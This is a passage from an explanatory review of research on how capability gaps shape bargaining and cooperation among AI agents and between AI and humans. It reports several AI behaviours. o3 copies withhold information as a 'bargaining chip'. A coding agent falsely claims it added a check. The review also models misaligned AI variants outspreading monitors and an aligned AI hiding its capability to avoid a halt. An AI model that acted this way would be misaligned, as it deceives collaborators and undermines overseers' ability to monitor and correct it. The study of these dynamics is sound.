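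Being predictable therefore helps Bobble by making it easier to trust. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated party is the only obstacle to cooperation, there is an equilibrium that is better for both sides if simulation takes few enough resources. However, the equilibrium in which Alice refuses to deal can still exist.

In other games, prediction hurts one side or both. In a zero-sum game, such as one where the simulator wins by guessing the other side's number, only the simulator can gain. Kovařík and colleagues also give a game in which the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1 while the simulated player's rises from 1 to 2. The simulated player can commit to a move that favors it, knowing that the simulator will see the move and adapt, much like Schelling's buyer with his binding bet. In a third example, two partners could earn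 100 each from a business, but one must protect its profit with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money, so the first would never join.

These results assume that simulation reveals the exact action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the simulated agent can make random choices that nobody can foresee, so Alice learns only the probabilities. In its version of the trust game, she gains $20,000 if the agent cooperates and loses $100,000 if it cheats. The agent's owner can set it to cooperate just over 83% of the time, barely enough for her to accept. Her expected gain is then close to zero, too little to cover the cost of simulating, so trust collapses again.

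Alice does better if she also has the option of trusting the agent partially, which gains her $10,000 if it cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it cheats. To earn her full trust, the agent must now cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives her an expected gain of nearly $6,000 before the cost of simulating. Both sides can profit if simulation is cheap. A party that cannot fully predict its partner may still cooperate with it by limiting how much is at stake.

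A weaker agent is probably easier to simulate than a stronger one, so a capability gap could make the weaker agent's promises credible while leaving the stronger agent's impossible to check. The weaker agent would then have to rely on the stronger one valuing future dealings, which may be a poor safeguard. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that simulation works only if the simulated agent can't tell the simulation from a real encounter and its owner doesn't replace it afterwards. They expect the first condition to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

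### Choosing and punishing partners

Parties that can choose their partners can avoid weak ones as well as cheats. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) had 336 people, in groups of eight, play 24 rounds of a game like that of Hauser and colleagues. Each player had an endowment of 75 or 25 and a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3. The researchers assigned partners in half of the groups, while players in the other half ranked each round the types of partner they wanted.

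Contributions fell over time when partners were assigned but stayed fairly steady when players could choose them. But with partner choice, rich and productive players paired with each other in 73% of rounds. Poor and unproductive players paired with each other in 67% of rounds, although they named their own type as first choice in only 17%. Rich and productive players received 52% of the earnings from cooperation under partner choice, compared with 34% under assignment, while poor and unproductive players received 9%, compared with 20%. Groups' total earnings did not clearly differ between the two conditions, so partner choice mainly shifted the gains towards the rich and productive players.

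Pairs of rich, productive players stayed together for 9.7 rounds on average, while pairs of one such player and a poor, unproductive one lasted 1.4 rounds. If each pair had a constant chance of breaking up, δ would be about 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. Under the condition from Hauser and colleagues, full cooperation requires a δ of about 0.18 for two rich, productive players and 0.69 for a mixed pair. By this rough calculation, mixed pairs broke up too soon to sustain full cooperation. The strong player also has better alternatives if cooperation breaks down, so it risks less by cheating a weak partner.

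Weak players can gain leverage by acting together. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.8 tokens to every member of the group, as in the treatments above where both productivities were 1.6. A player with 75 tokens needs a δ of at least 0.75 to cooperate with one partner who has 25. With three such partners, all of whom would stop contributing if it cheated, it needs a δ of only 0.25, the same as with one partner who also has 75.

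Such a threat requires the group to agree on what counts as cheating, which is harder when its members are unequal. In the treatment where the more productive player was poorer, both players contributed 25 tokens in 12% of rounds. That was everything the poorer player had but only a third of the richer player's endowment. The richer player may have thought equal amounts were fair, while the poorer one could reasonably have expected both to give the same share of their endowments. Hauser and colleagues warn that unequal groups may disagree about which norm to enforce, and that richer members may be able to corrupt the institutions that punish cheating.

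## How differences in capability affect AI agents that share a goal

Agents with a common goal have no reason to cheat one another, but they can still work badly together. An agent may fail to pass on what it knows, misread a message or talk a teammate out of a correct answer. Whether a weak agent helps or hinders a strong one depends mostly on which part of the work each does and whether anything checks the results.

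### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment in which agents had nothing to lose by helping each other. Ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent began with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to finish, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. There was no penalty for requesting or sending a piece, and the sender kept its copy. Every agent's instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue.

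A simple program completed 204 tasks by always requesting needed information, sending it and submitting finished work. The table gives each model's output as a share of that total. To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues also automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automated, a low score suggests that agents withheld information, and when sending was automated, it suggests they failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished work.

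| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the task almost perfectly when help arrived automatically, but its copies did not give one another that help. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. The evidence that o3-mini withheld help deliberately is weaker. It answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated but did much worse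 when requests were sent automatically, so the number of requests may have confused it.

The weaker o3-mini finished three times as many tasks as o3, but this does not show that capability generally makes agents less cooperative. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a general leaderboard rating was 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Each team used only one model, so the experiment cannot show how o3 would treat a weaker partner.

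Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit finished tasks at once. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The second, a bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75%. The third hid other agents' revenues, public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though only to about 12% of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used the hidden information to coordinate.

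The paper concludes that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. The results fit this only loosely. By the paper's test, GPT-5-mini was unwilling rather than incompetent, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus.

### Two coding agents against one

Agents that are willing to cooperate can still do worse together than one agent working alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, working in its own copy and exchanging messages with its partner. A pair succeeded if the two agents' merged changes passed the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents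 to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Early planning helped prevent conflicts, which occurred in 29% of runs that opened with a plan and 51% of those that did not.

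Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. In one case, an agent said it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the claim and could not see the other agent's copy of the code to verify it. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

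Better organisation has since removed most of this loss. *Relic* (2026) describes a system for organising agents into lasting teams and tests it on 47 of the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 tasks, an ordinary pair 13 and a pair organised by the system 28. The newer model's success rate therefore still halved in an ordinary pair. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the organised pair was better than a single agent.

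The performance of weaker models seems to drop more as teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks in simulation, the small model InternVL3.5-8B succeeded 17% of the time in teams of two and 8% in teams of four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

### Misread messages

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse AI agents perform when they have to communicate to solve a problem. It used 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent could usually solve, and compared the score of one agent that had all the information with the score of two agents that each had half. Across 11 models, the more capable ones lost less by working in pairs, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score.

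In a typical failure, one agent stated something that appeared in neither half of the puzzle. Its partner did not ask for the facts it lacked, neither agent put the two halves together, and the partner accepted the answer without reworking it. Instructions aimed at all four mistakes recovered 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to rework the answer, the others recovered only 10%, which could be due to chance.

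When Sun and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, the mixed groups scored closer to all-strong groups than to all-weak ones. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. Replacing one weak agent with a strong one raised the score by 0.38, and replacing one strong agent with a weak one lowered it by 0.14.

The outcome can also depend on which agent speaks first. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of agents find a route through a maze when each could see only half of the squares. In one failed attempt, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mistake.

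When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When it went first, o3 set out a complete coordinate system, but when it went second, it partly copied GPT-4.1-mini's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak agents that did the rest of the work themselves, but bringing o3 in later helped less. The stronger model does not always need to go first, though. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 when GPT-5 went first and 0.76 when GPT-4.1-nano did.

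### Deferring to the wrong member

Agents that all have the same information must still decide whose answer to use. Suppose a strong agent is right 80% of the time, two weak ones are each right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right 93% of the time. But if the team needs two members to agree on the right answer, it succeeds only 54% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong agent alone. *OrchSLM* (2026) notes that adding a model to a team of small models makes it more likely that someone has the right answer, but the added model's wrong votes make that answer harder to pick out.

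Agents that share a goal can't always rely on discussion to reach the best answer, because they often fail to recognise the better argument. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weak agent to a debate with a stronger one could produce worse answers than no debate at all.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, measured when a different teammate helps. Three agents answered a question separately, read one another's answers and revised their own. The researchers compared teams of three identical models with teams in which a different model replaced one of them. The two remaining agents' gain in accuracy after one exchange was roughly

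gain ≈ κ × max(0, Γ) × ρ

Γ is the newcomer's lead in accuracy over the other two agents, in percentage points. ρ is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one when the newcomer has it, and κ is about 1.1. When the other two agents were copies of the small model Qwen-7B, a newcomer with a 9-point lead brought a gain of 8 points, and one with a 21.5-point lead brought a gain of 17. ρ was about 0.6 in both cases.

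The formula fits the data very closely, but partly by construction. If the newcomer gets right nearly everything that the others do, Γ is the share of questions on which it can correct them. In a better test, the formula was fitted to other teams and predicted a gain of 15 points; the observed gain was 17.

Adding a weaker agent to a group doesn't always make the stronger agents less accurate. Nilayam and colleagues added a Qwen-7B agent to two copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was 11 points more accurate on the questions used. At first, the Gemma agents corrected more of their wrong answers but also abandoned more of their right ones, and their accuracy rose by only about one point.

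A strong teammate raised accuracy mainly by passing on its own answers. In the five settings that allowed a full comparison, the team's majority answer was never more accurate than the strongest member's best result. Five rounds of debate typically used about 60 times as many tokens as asking the stronger model once. Anyone who can use that model directly usually has little reason to put it in a debate with weaker ones.

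Agents may also fail to defer even when they know who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four small models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One member had information from experts about every item. The teams' errors were 79% larger than that member's, and 82% larger when everyone knew which member it was. The other members tended to propose a compromise between its ranking and theirs, and teams that compromised more did worse. Errors also grew with team size.

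More capable models appear to defer better. Pappu and colleagues report that on five academic tests, teams including models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member can. Compared with their best single member, the teams were at most two points behind on four tests and 10.5 behind on the fifth. When they knew which member was best at each question, they beat their best single member on four of the five tests, though in practice somebody would have to supply that information.

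If nobody can identify the expert, voting may be safer than discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that a simple vote beat debate by about one percentage point in mixed teams of three small models and by two in mixed pairs. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate members increased voting's advantage. Debate was clearly better only when all the members were strong, and then by less than half a percentage point.

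### Chains and weak links

Many jobs pass from one agent to the next, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the whole job succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

When every agent on a team must complete its step for a job to succeed, a wider spread in reliability lowers the team's success rate for a given average. Four agents that are each 90% reliable finish 66% of jobs. If three are 99% reliable and one is 63% reliable, the average is still 90%, but the team finishes only 61%. Improving the weakest agent usually helps most. In the second team, making one of the strong agents perfect would raise the success rate to 62%, while raising the weak agent's reliability by ten percentage points would raise it to 71%.

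Checking the weak agent's work can reduce the damage. Suppose a strong agent catches 90% of the weak agent's failures and sends those back for one more attempt, which again has a 63% chance of success. The weak step then succeeds 84% of the time and the whole chain 81%, assuming the strong agent never rejects good work.

A weak agent can also improve a chain if it is better than its teammates at one of the steps. Suppose agent A succeeds at 95% of plans and 70% of coding jobs, and agent B succeeds at 70% of plans and 95% of coding jobs. Either agent alone finishes 67% of projects. Together they finish 90% if A plans and B codes, but only 49% if they swap roles. An agent that is worse at both steps cannot raise the success rate this way, although it might save money or time.

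Time savings depend on whether the work can be divided. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that teams tend to do well when members can work in parallel and badly when each step depends on the one before. Even parallel work can stall if everyone has to wait for one slow agent.

### Who should plan and who should carry out the work

In many teams, one agent plans and others carry out the plan. Several experiments suggest that the planner should be the stronger one. *PEAR* (2025) found that a team scored around 50% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out the work. When Gemini 2.0 Flash planned, teams scored only about 30%, even with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing the work. In *AOrchestra* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 80% of tasks when another Gemini 3 Flash directed them and 57% when the much smaller Qwen3-8B did. Both teams did better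 than a single Gemini 3 Flash agent, which completed 49%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that strong workers mattered more than a strong lead on a web-research benchmark, for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Among Anthropic models, a weak lead with strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for an all-strong team. Among OpenAI and Google models, mixed teams did worse than uniform ones. General capability may also be a poor guide to how well a model directs others. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to coordinate stronger models and tools, and it outperformed GPT-5 in the same role on a difficult exam at any given budget.

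The best way to assign models to roles depends on the task. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested all 16 ways of assigning four models to the roles of planner and executor, in five kinds of work. They compared each mixed team with the result of splitting the same money between two teams, each using one of the two models in both roles. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 percentage points. With the roles reversed, the same two models fell 8 points short of it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short. On questions about financial documents, where all four models were about equally accurate, mixing them made almost no difference.

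The executor typically cost six times as much as the planner, mainly because it read the output of every tool it used. A cheap executor that works well can therefore save a lot of money. Some mixed teams performed as well as the best uniform team at a twelfth of the cost.

With newer models, cheap agents were more useful for planning. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild programs from their documentation and a working copy whose code it could not see. Sol could delegate to other copies of Sol or to the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna agents that explored the program and reported back gave Sol 47.5% of the improvement that Sol helpers did, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna agents wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more. Using Luna agents to test the finished program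 made almost no difference.

A strong lead can ignore a poor report more easily than it can repair poor code, which may explain why weak agents helped with planning and harmed coding. But the advantage of planning was specific to programs whose behaviour the agents had to discover. On another benchmark, which supplied the program's structure in advance, Samway and colleagues found that helpers were most useful for writing code.

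### When a wider spread helps a team

If the spread of capability widens because one agent improves, the team usually benefits, as long as the others adopt its answers or it does the step that fails most often. If the spread widens because a weaker agent joins, the team benefits when the newcomer is cheap to run, adds something the others lack and does work that a stronger agent can check or discard. The newcomer is likely to do harm if it has an equal vote, carries out a step that nobody checks or creates more coordination work than useful work.

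Working in a team also helps an agent less when it can already do the job alone. *TeamBench* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which copies of the same model took separate roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working in a team, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2. GPT-5.4 Mini, which was already fairly good at the tasks, lost 4.

How much an agent benefits from teammates depends on how well it does the particular task alone, which its general capability may not predict. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gained 37 to 47 points from a team structure on four benchmarks. On three of them, the agent working alone had answered at least 89% of questions without using any of its tools. Forcing it to investigate before answering, or to make as many calls as the team did, closed at most 37% of the gap. A strong model can therefore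 benefit from teammates on tasks it handles carelessly alone.

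## What happens to agreements when the gap itself is changing

Two agents that start with equal capabilities may differ widely a year later. A steady gap mainly affects how they divide the gains from a deal, but a gap that both expect to grow can prevent a deal, because the agent that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to.

### How often unequal agents meet

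Suppose two agents meet at random in a population whose capability is log-normal with log spread s. The difference between their log capabilities then follows a bell curve with standard deviation s√2. One agent is more than twice as capable as the other if this difference exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, in either direction, so

P(gap of more than twofold) = 2[1 − Φ(ln 2/(s√2))]

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. At a log spread of 0.5, z is 0.98 and the chance is 33%. At a log spread of 1, z is 0.49 and the chance is 62%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has shown that AI capability is log-normal. The table applies the formula to the log spreads in earlier examples.

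| Log spread | What would produce it | Chance of a gap above twofold | Chance of a gap above tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leading developers' best models, May 2026 | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.35 | Developers that catch up with one another | 17% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | One year of independent growth from an equal start | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | The invented mix of four agents in use | 56% | 6% |
| 1 | Four years of independent growth | 62% | 10% |

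Owners rarely choose partners at random. If partners' log capabilities have standard deviation s and correlation r, the gap between them has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). With s = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the chance of at least a twofold gap in capability from 62% to 27%. In an experiment by Stallen and colleagues, strong players paired up with each other. Haggling creates the opposite incentive, because a strong agent profits most from a weak opponent. If strong agents seek out weak ones and the correlation is −0.5, the chance of at least a twofold gap rises to 69%. The weak side may not resist, since people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

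Developers can also change places often while the spread stays constant. In the catch-up example, the log spread settles at 0.35, but luck keeps changing the developers' order. A developer's position now and its position a year later have a correlation of e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the more capable of two developers has a 38% chance of being behind the other after a year. The gap between someone who pays for a frontier model and someone who uses a cheap one can last much longer, even as both models improve.

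### Why a rising party cannot keep its promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a peaceful deal would spare both the damage of war. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing cannot commit to keeping the deal once it is stronger.

Suppose two firms' agents run a joint business that earns 100 in each of ten periods. Either firm can break up the partnership and fight for the customers. A fight drives away a fifth of the business, and the winner keeps the remaining 80 a period. The firms are equally strong now, so each expects 40 a period from a fight, or 400 over all ten. But from the second period onwards, one firm will have a much better agent, and the other's chance of winning will fall to one in eight. The weaker firm could then expect only 10 a period from a fight, so its partner would have to offer it no more than that.

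The rising firm can give away at most the full 100 from the current period. If the declining firm waits, it gets at most 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. It can get 400 by fighting at once, so it fights. Both firms would prefer an even split throughout, which would give each 500, but the rising firm would have no reason to honour it after the first period.

Nobody in this example misjudges anyone's strength or motives, so better information would not help. Fearon stresses that the declining side acts because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an attack. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk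 war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for such breakdowns. Let B be everything there is to divide from now on, and let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting. Leaving out discounting, no peaceful agreement can hold if

M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − M₁(now) − M₂(now)

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding a fight. In the example, the rising firm can secure 400 now and 9 × 70 = 630 from the next period on, a shift of 230, while the surplus is 1,000 − 800 = 200. The deal would fail even if the rising firm gave up the entire first period's 100 and later kept only the 70 a period that it could win by fighting. The declining firm would then get 100 + 9 × 30 = 370, which is less than the 400 it could secure by fighting now.

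The same decline may do no harm if it is slow. Suppose the amount the declining firm could win each period falls from 40 to 34, 26, 16 and finally 10. The total it could secure over the remaining periods then never drops by more than 98 from one period to the next, and the rising firm can make up for each drop out of that period's 100. The declining firm takes nearly all of the 100 in each of the first three periods and ends with a total of 400, while the rising firm ends with 600.

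A large payment in advance would also work. If the rising firm could borrow 210 and hand over 310 at the start, the other firm would do as well by waiting as by fighting. The rising side can also limit its new strength or share it. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. An AI developer could similarly give a partner access to its new model.

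Repeated dealings offer no protection if the side that acts first can eliminate the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, so the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is missing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's arguments to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligent AI. Between two purchasing agents, acting early usually means something milder, such as signing with another supplier while good terms are still available.

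### When the lead keeps changing hands

Power that moves back and forth can make agreements easier to sustain. *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) models groups that compete for political power. In the model, frequent changes of power encourage compromise, so the groups can sustain a larger set of efficient agreements. This result contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group leads to fewer economic distortions.

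In a simple repeated game, two agents share 100 equally in each round. The stronger one can instead grab 70, leaving the other 10 and wasting 20. After the first grab, whoever is stronger grabs in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, equal sharing is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to each agent. If the same agent always stays stronger, grabbing is worth 700 to it, so equal sharing collapses. If the lead has a 50% chance of changing hands each round, grabbing is worth only 430 to the current leader, because it will often be the weaker agent later. Equal sharing survives as long as the lead changes at least once every nine rounds on average. A permanent leader would keep to a deal only if it got a larger share, such as 75 of the 100.

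This is consistent with Powell's condition, which depends on the total a side can secure from now on. That total barely changes if a side loses the lead for a few weeks, but changes a great deal if the loss is permanent. The frequent changes at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index should therefore encourage compromise among the leading developers. They do little to help people with cheap agents, who are never in the lead. A developer can also end this turnover by using a brief lead to lock out its rivals.

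### Deals that buy more capability

A deal can widen the gap if the leader gains more from it and spends those gains on a better model or more computing power, while copying narrows the gap. In the catch-up example, copying closes gaps at a rate of 1 per year. Suppose the leader's larger gains from deals widen them at a rate of 0.5 per year, an invented figure. Gaps then close at a net rate of 0.5, and the log spread settles at 0.5 instead of 0.35. The chance that two random agents differ by more than a factor of two rises from 17% to 33%. If gains from deals widened gaps faster than copying closed them, the spread would grow without limit.

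Nobody appears to have measured this feedback for AI agents. It is probably weak when an agent saves a household a few dollars on a used bike, because the household would have to choose to spend the savings on a better agent. It could be much stronger for a developer whose agents earn the revenue that pays for its next training run.

A party may refuse a profitable deal if it expects the deal to strengthen the other side in later bargaining. Suppose a sale earns each side 10 but improves the buyer's agent so much that the seller loses 2 in each of ten later deals. The seller would end up 10 worse off, so it refuses. A developer faces the same problem when it sells access to a model that a rival can distil.

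States have this problem when they bargain over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, because every concession strengthens the side that receives it. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result that the two sides never fight if small concessions change their chances of winning only slightly. A concession that causes a sudden jump in those chances, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, which is 25 percentage points when fighting destroys a fifth. Parties could therefore transfer capability in small instalments when a single large transfer would end the relationship.

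### Mohseni's model of humans and AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a model with two parties, humans and AI. It examines the hope that humans will keep benefiting from AI because the two need each other.

Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. That can be worse than what it had before the parties met. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money prefers paying to having his windows broken, but he was better off before the gang arrived.

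In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, I, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human work. If it gives humans a share x, it produces 1 − x of its maximum output. If it works alone with all the resources, it produces I. An AI that does not care about humans will therefore give up at most 1 − I. Let h be the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI, and m the share that keeps their labour and institutions going. Both sides can do better than they would without each other if and only if

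I < 1 − max(m, h)

The AI's capability is absent from this condition because it raises the AI's output by the same factor with or without human help.

In one of Mohseni's examples, AI makes resources so productive that humans need only a third of them to be as well off as before. An AI with an independence of 0.5 would concede as much as half, so both sides can gain. At 0.8, it would concede no more than a fifth. The cost of conflict for humans is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they lose if talks fail. If that fraction is half, they would accept any share above about 13%. A deal that gave them 15% would be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, but it would leave humans worse off than before AI.

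Humans have a second source of leverage if they can harm the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction c of its maximum output in a breakdown, the most it will give up rises from 1 − I to 1 − I + c. Mohseni assumes that c shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the same damage is then a smaller fraction of its maximum output.

An AI's dependence on humans makes a good deal for them possible but does not guarantee one. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get the greater of their disagreement payoff and the minimum that keeps them working. On Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence. Exchange stops benefiting humans when independence reaches about 0.34, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until 0.67. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share, but never above 1 − I. The share falls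 when humans compete with each other, and if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

Once an AI no longer needs humans and they cannot harm it, only its care for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni measures that care, or alignment, from 0 to 1. The alignment required approaches 1 as the AI's capability grows if its goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans.

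Mohseni also finds Fearon's commitment problem. Humans make a first deal and can then halt the AI's development if they expect a worse deal later. In a numerical example with an uncaring AI, they halted development in 65% of possible later situations even though another deal would have been better for both sides. Raising the AI's alignment to 0.8 increased this to 86%, apparently because humans had a better first deal to protect. The wasteful halts disappeared only at an alignment of about 0.995. An AI that could bind itself to later terms would avoid these halts at any level of alignment. But if humans halt every AI they know is highly capable, even an aligned AI may have reason to hide its capability.

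The last part of the model replaces the single AI with a population of variants, which spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share a. Misaligned variants leave them nothing, but monitors catch each one with probability q and take a fraction f of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

f × q < a

Suppose aligned variants give up 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of what they have, the expected penalty is only 15%, so the misaligned variants take over. Taking 50% instead would raise the expected penalty to 25% and stop them.

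If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Suppose the monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants when those variants are rare, and take half the resources of the ones they catch. The misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more than half.

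### Objections and the opposing view

Some very unequal partners in nature stay together, such as cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that in such cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. By contrast, one single-celled organism lost its mitochondrion after it acquired a substitute, and most of America's horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

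Another objection is that economic growth will make humans cheap to support. Mohseni answers that an AI that doesn't care about humans still loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them, but concedes that near-perfect alignment would be unnecessary if human productivity grew as fast as AI capability. Laws and institutions protect humans only while the AI would lose enough by breaking the rules, or if whoever enforces them cares about humans.

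An AI that does not need humans might leave them alone. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as humans lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to, just as people today rarely need to fight hunter-gatherers to get what they want. Barnett also expects AI to create so much wealth that humans would be better off than if AI had never existed, even if AIs extorted some of that wealth.

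Mohseni agrees that humans would be no worse off than before if a breakdown in talks did them no harm. But an AI could harm humans without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A commenter on Barnett's essay adds that an AI that had extorted money once could make a larger demand five minutes later. The disagreement is over whether humans could keep what they already have if they refused a deal. Barnett's point that AI increases total wealth does not settle this, because humans could still end up with less than they had before.

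In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more optimistic about AIs of moderate power, which could resist human control but would risk losing a conflict. They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they and humans can trade in many small deals. In their three-round example, a surprise attack yields a payoff of 10, while honest trade yields 12. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, so each side will trade honestly only if it expects the other to.

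Some argue that even an AI better than humans at everything would gain from trade, because it could leave less valuable tasks to humans and spend its time on more valuable ones. Mohseni replies that human work must be worth more to the AI than the share of resources humans need, which is a much stronger requirement than being worth something.

The reward for attacking stays the same throughout Salib and Goldstein's example. If trade enriched the AI until an attack in the last round was worth more than 12 to it, humans would foresee this and do better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from humans. They suggest making its rights conditional on not improving itself without human oversight, and investing in human defences so that the AI still has reason to fear a conflict. They also argue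 that an AI of moderate power without rights would try to disempower humans anyway, so at worst trade would delay the conflict. They acknowledge that the delay could make humans certain to lose a conflict they might have won earlier.

### What carries over to strong and weak AI agents

Mohseni's condition for exchange applies to any two parties if one can work without the other. A partnership between two AI agents is in danger when the stronger agent can do the weaker one's part of the work nearly as well on its own. A widening capability gap does not by itself end the partnership.

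Weak agents are also easy to replace, because thousands of owners can run the same cheap model. Like the identical human groups, they can therefore expect little more than their disagreement payoff unless they bargain together or control something scarce, such as access to a company's records.

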